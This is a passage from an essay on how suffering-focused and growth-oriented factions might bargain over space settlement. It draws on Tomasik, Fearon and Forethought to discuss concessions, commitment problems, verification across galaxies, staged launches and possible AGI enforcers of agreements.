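The growth-oriented side could instead offer a concession on Earth, such as ending factory farming, which would spare billions of animals a year. Many suffering reducers would welcome this, but such concessions best suit those who give extra weight to suffering that is happening now. By the rough figures used earlier, a single galaxy where everything went wrong could hold 5 × 10²⁰ miserable people at once. A suffering reducer who is time-neutral and counts all suffering equally shouldn't give up even a small chance of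 preventing that in exchange for any reform on one planet.

Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred makes them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to exchange one sacred value for another. For example, someone who thinks it monstrous to put a price on torture might still acknowledge that other people may settle the stars, in return for a permanent ban on the worst kinds of simulation.

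### Does a cheap concession count for little?

In the best trades, each side gives up something it hardly misses and the other side badly wants. If a farmer lets her neighbours cross a field she isn't using, she loses nothing and they save an hour's walk. The favour is valuable to them because of the time it saves, even though she gives up nothing. Similarly, a suffering reducer shouldn't value a useful delay any less because the growth-oriented side loses only a few galaxies.

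She may reasonably ask for more than a delay, though. When p is 0.9, the growth-oriented side can gain at most 0.1 from a deal, and the million-year delay still leaves it a gain of 0.0998. Suppose the parties could also add safeguards, with diminishing returns: giving up 1 per cent of the value of expansion cuts suffering by 10 per cent, 4 per cent cuts it by 20 per cent, and 9 per cent cuts it by 30 per cent. Under Nash's rule, the growth-oriented side would then give up about 4.8 per cent, which would cut suffering by about 22 per cent. If p were 0.99, it would give up only about 0.4 per cent, which would cut suffering by about 6 per cent.

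The growth-oriented side offers nothing by promising to wait if it would have waited anyway. For example, if it would spend a century on research for its own reasons, the disagreement point already includes that century of delay.

A promise that gives up little is also weak evidence of good faith. Fearon points out that rivals have reasons to misrepresent themselves, so the other side may learn little from their stated intentions. People who intended to ignore every welfare rule after launch would agree to a century's delay as readily as people who meant to keep the rules, because either group would lose only one part in 55 million of the value of expansion. Spending 5 per cent of that value on safeguards before launch would be much more convincing.

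The table compares several deals when p is 0.9. Apart from the loss of galaxies, the figures are illustrative.

| Terms | Growth-oriented side | Suffering-focused side |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.9 | −90 |
| Wait a million years, learn nothing | 0.9998 | −99.98 |
| Wait a million years, cut suffering by 40% | 0.9998 | −60 |
| Leave one galaxy in ten empty, launch now | 0.9 | −90 |
| Launch now under welfare rules that cost 1% and cut suffering by 40% | 0.99 | −60 |
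| Wait a century for better rules that cost 1% and cut suffering by 60% | 0.99 | −40 |

Dividing the territory helps neither side, because each values a tenth of the galaxies exactly as much as a 10 per cent chance of deciding about all of them. The suffering-focused side would do better to trade its tenth away. Tomasik compares suffering software to pollution. Suffering reducers could give up stars they might otherwise have controlled if the other side agreed to use slightly less efficient software that doesn't suffer.

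Welfare rules are better than delay if people already know how to write them. Nobody yet knows which programs can suffer, so delay is useful mainly because it gives people time to write better rules.

### When people with different moral views can trade

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider trade between moral views more generally, and expect large gains where people want different things from the universe. For example, people who want a familiar kind of utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups may also differ in which kinds of planet they care about, whether they care more about our own solar system than distant galaxies, how patient they are, and how willing they are to take risks.

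MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful about people who don't discount the future and for whom twice the resources are twice as good. These people lose the least from delay. If two such groups each want to fill the galaxies with something very specific, a compromise probably won't satisfy either much better than keeping its own share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calculates that if two groups each control one galaxy, trade can at most double what each gets, even if both get almost everything they want from both galaxies. In the worked bargain, the growth-oriented side can gain even less, going from 0.9 to 1.

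But such groups can gain more if the same resources can serve both. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom founding a society whose members are both blissful and wise. A settlement full of good lives with almost no agony could work the same way. The suffering-focused side doesn't need galaxies of its own, because it mainly wants other people's to be free of suffering. That makes this bargain more promising than most deals between patient people who want as much as possible. The gains would shrink if removing the last traces of suffering took a huge amount of resources, or if the suffering-focused side insisted on removing them no matter how much it took.

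MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Even if he gives in, he may wish she had never existed. A growth-oriented group could similarly announce a needlessly cruel plan for expansion and demand a reward for dropping it. The parties should therefore base the disagreement point on what each side would have done if there had been nobody to bargain with, though that may be hard to establish. If even a few threats were carried out, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade for anyone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness.

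Trade can also fail if a few people hold all the power, because suffering-focused values may then have no representative. A majority might also ban whatever a minority cares most about without offering the minority anything in return. A vote could therefore produce an unconditional launch or a permanent ban even where a compromise would be better for both sides.

### Why each side might break its promise

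In the worked bargain, both sides keep their word, but each has a strong reason not to. Before launch, the suffering-focused side can refuse ever to accept that the plan meets the release condition. It would get −60 from launching on the agreed terms and 0 from never launching. After launch, the growth-oriented side can ignore the safeguards and keep what it would have given up for them, and the other side can no longer stop it.

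A commitment problem, in Fearon's sense, arises when a deal would benefit both sides if someone could enforce it, but at least one side will later have a reason to break it. His main example is a state whose power is growing. It may sincerely offer its neighbour good terms today, but it can't bind itself not to demand more when it is stronger. The neighbour may attack now, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept.

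A launch would be an extreme case of such a shift in power. The suffering-focused side would have its greatest influence the day before and almost none the day after. If it expects the growth-oriented side to drop the safeguards once the probes have left, it has good reason to withhold its consent even if the safeguards are excellent. The growth-oriented side can foresee this, so it may never agree to wait, and the bargain can collapse even if both sides are honest at the start.

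In the example, the suffering-focused side can gain from the deal even if it thinks the safeguards will probably fail. If the safeguards cut suffering by 40 per cent when they hold and by nothing when they don't, that side gains as long as their chance of holding is above 25 per cent.

The growth-oriented side's risk in agreeing to wait depends on how much strength it loses in the meantime. Suppose it starts with a 90 per cent chance of launching successfully against opposition. If it keeps that chance, a broken promise would leave it roughly where it started. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, because it has dismantled its launchers or lost public support, it would need to be about 80 per cent sure that the other side would consent. If its opponents start with only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, and its own chance of success would again fall to 50 per cent, it should sign only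 if the chance of bad faith is below about two in a million. No treaty has ever been that reliable. So although opponents with a one-in-a-million chance could in principle obtain a delay of 5,500 years, in practice they would probably obtain none.

Tomasik hopes that repeated dealings will keep people honest, because the two sides meet often over funding, policies and public statements. Each can cooperate first and temporarily withdraw if the other doesn't reciprocate. That is good advice for the years before launch, but the last decision before a launch is more like Fearon's example of two gunslingers. Both would prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't keep them honest, because the victim of a betrayal can't retaliate.

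### Checking on distant settlements

On Earth, people can send inspectors and get an answer within days. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which he puts at 110 million light years across. Representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to reach the centre, even as radio signals, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. He calculates that the congress could hold about 10,000 rounds in a trillion years, though he acknowledges that this ignores the expansion of space. A round for the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years.

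Even that would be far too slow to supervise software that can run millions of lives in an afternoon. The inspectors would also have nobody to protect them. Tomasik points out that the inhabitants of a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors, and that it isn't clear how those inhabitants could prove at the next congress that they hadn't. He would rather have supporters of every faction live in every galaxy, so they could keep each other in check. But one faction might still wipe out the others in a galaxy, and it could take millions of years for anyone elsewhere to find out.

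That is why he thinks terms would be easiest to settle before launch, when the factions could divide the universe into separate territories or agree on one payload to send everywhere. With a common payload, nobody can cheat by taking more than their share of galaxies, since every galaxy gets the same thing. This option would also suit the suffering-focused side better, because that side could build its safeguards into every settlement.

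A common payload works only if the machines keep their original goals. Tomasik thinks that would be very hard for complex systems that go on learning for billions of years. By contrast, *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly into the far future, and that institutions built on it could pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Nobody has built anything like this, so the suffering-focused side shouldn't rely on it entirely. However, the growth-oriented side needs some of the same stability, since machines that lose their welfare rules may also lose the goal of creating good lives.

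### Ways to make the promises hold

A final date would protect the growth-oriented side from an endless wait. The agreement might allow launches after 500 years whatever had happened by then, and a wait of that length would lose only one part in 11 million of the galaxies. But the growth-oriented side could then do nothing for 500 years and launch without safeguards. In the example, the suffering-focused side should accept such a date only if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the safeguards will be ready by then and people will use them.

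A default that both sides dislike would be better. Suppose that if the safeguards aren't ready by the final date, probes may go to only 70 per cent of the galaxies. The growth-oriented side would get 0.7 instead of about 1, and the suffering-focused side would get −70 instead of −60. Both would then do better by finishing the work on time than by obstructing it. Somebody would still have to keep the probes out of the remaining 30 per cent.

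Neutral judges could decide whether the plan was safe enough, but keeping them neutral for centuries would be hard because both sides would try to appoint sympathetic people. Even honest judges would need a written threshold, since the two sides disagree about how much risk is acceptable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, and Forethought describes an institution with an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Such an enforcer could solve the commitment problem if both sides could verify what it would do. But the enforcer would need enough power to stop everyone else, and a mistake in its constitution might be as permanent as a mistake in the probes.

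The parties could also launch in stages, sending a few probes to nearby stars and allowing more only if those settlements went well. This restores some of the repetition that Tomasik relies on, because a side that cheated early would risk losing the later launches. Ten stages of a century each would lose only about one in 5.5 million galaxies. However, a side that planned to cheat could keep to the bargain until the last stage.

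An early stage might also give away more than it seemed to. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says a main reason was the Finns' fear that he would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid. A first settlement that could build its own launchers would be a similar concession, because its owners might no longer need permission to found a second. The first probes should therefore be unable to make more probes.

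Fearon mentions that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of the source of its new strength. For the growth-oriented side, that would mean sharing control of the launchers, so that any launch needed both sides' consent. The suffering-focused side could also help design the payload and put its own inspectors or monitoring software aboard. Mixed crews wouldn't have to work everywhere. If they failed in 1 per cent of the galaxies and suffering there was as bad as it would have been without a deal, the suffering-focused side's result would fall only from −60 to −60.4. The larger danger is that giving each side a veto would make it easier to block the launch for ever, so joint control needs a default like the 70 per cent rule.

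The parties could also let the probes claim the galaxies now and delay only populating them. That would make a permanent ban harder to impose, but the suffering-focused side would lose its influence sooner. Launching now instead of waiting a century would save the growth-oriented side only one part in 55 million of the galaxies, which is a poor reason for the suffering-focused side to give up control of the launch. The suffering-focused side should agree only if it shares control of the probes or gets much stronger safeguards in return.

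### Who has to sign, and when

All this treats each side as if it were one person, but a single company or country that refused to sign could launch while everyone else waited. Each growth-oriented group would also like the others to pay for research and safeguards. Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even with very advanced technology, and notes that governments have usually solved it by forcing people to contribute. On the suffering-focused side, one group could accept the safeguards and promise to stop objecting, and another could then object and ask for more. *How to make the future better* suggests that restrictions on settlement could come from treaties or from the decisions of leading countries, especially the United States. A treaty would bind far more of the people who might build a launcher than a private agreement between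 two movements would.

It isn't obvious when suffering reducers should seek a compromise. Tomasik compares an early compromise to selling a start-up. Groupon refused Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. He thinks concern for wild animals may grow a great deal, which is a reason not to settle early for too little. But if power shifts towards people eager to expand, as he also expects, suffering reducers will get worse terms the longer they wait.

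The growth-oriented side may also become harder to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people now want mostly things that modest wealth could provide. Once they are very rich and have those things, they may want as many resources as they can get, and they may want to keep a distant galaxy that they would give up for little today. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* says that agreements about the wealth advanced AI might create have to come "early, or never", and the same is probably true of this bargain. Nobody yet knows who will control the first launchers, so each side still has some reason to insure itself against the other. Once one side is sure that it will control them, it has much less reason to offer anything.
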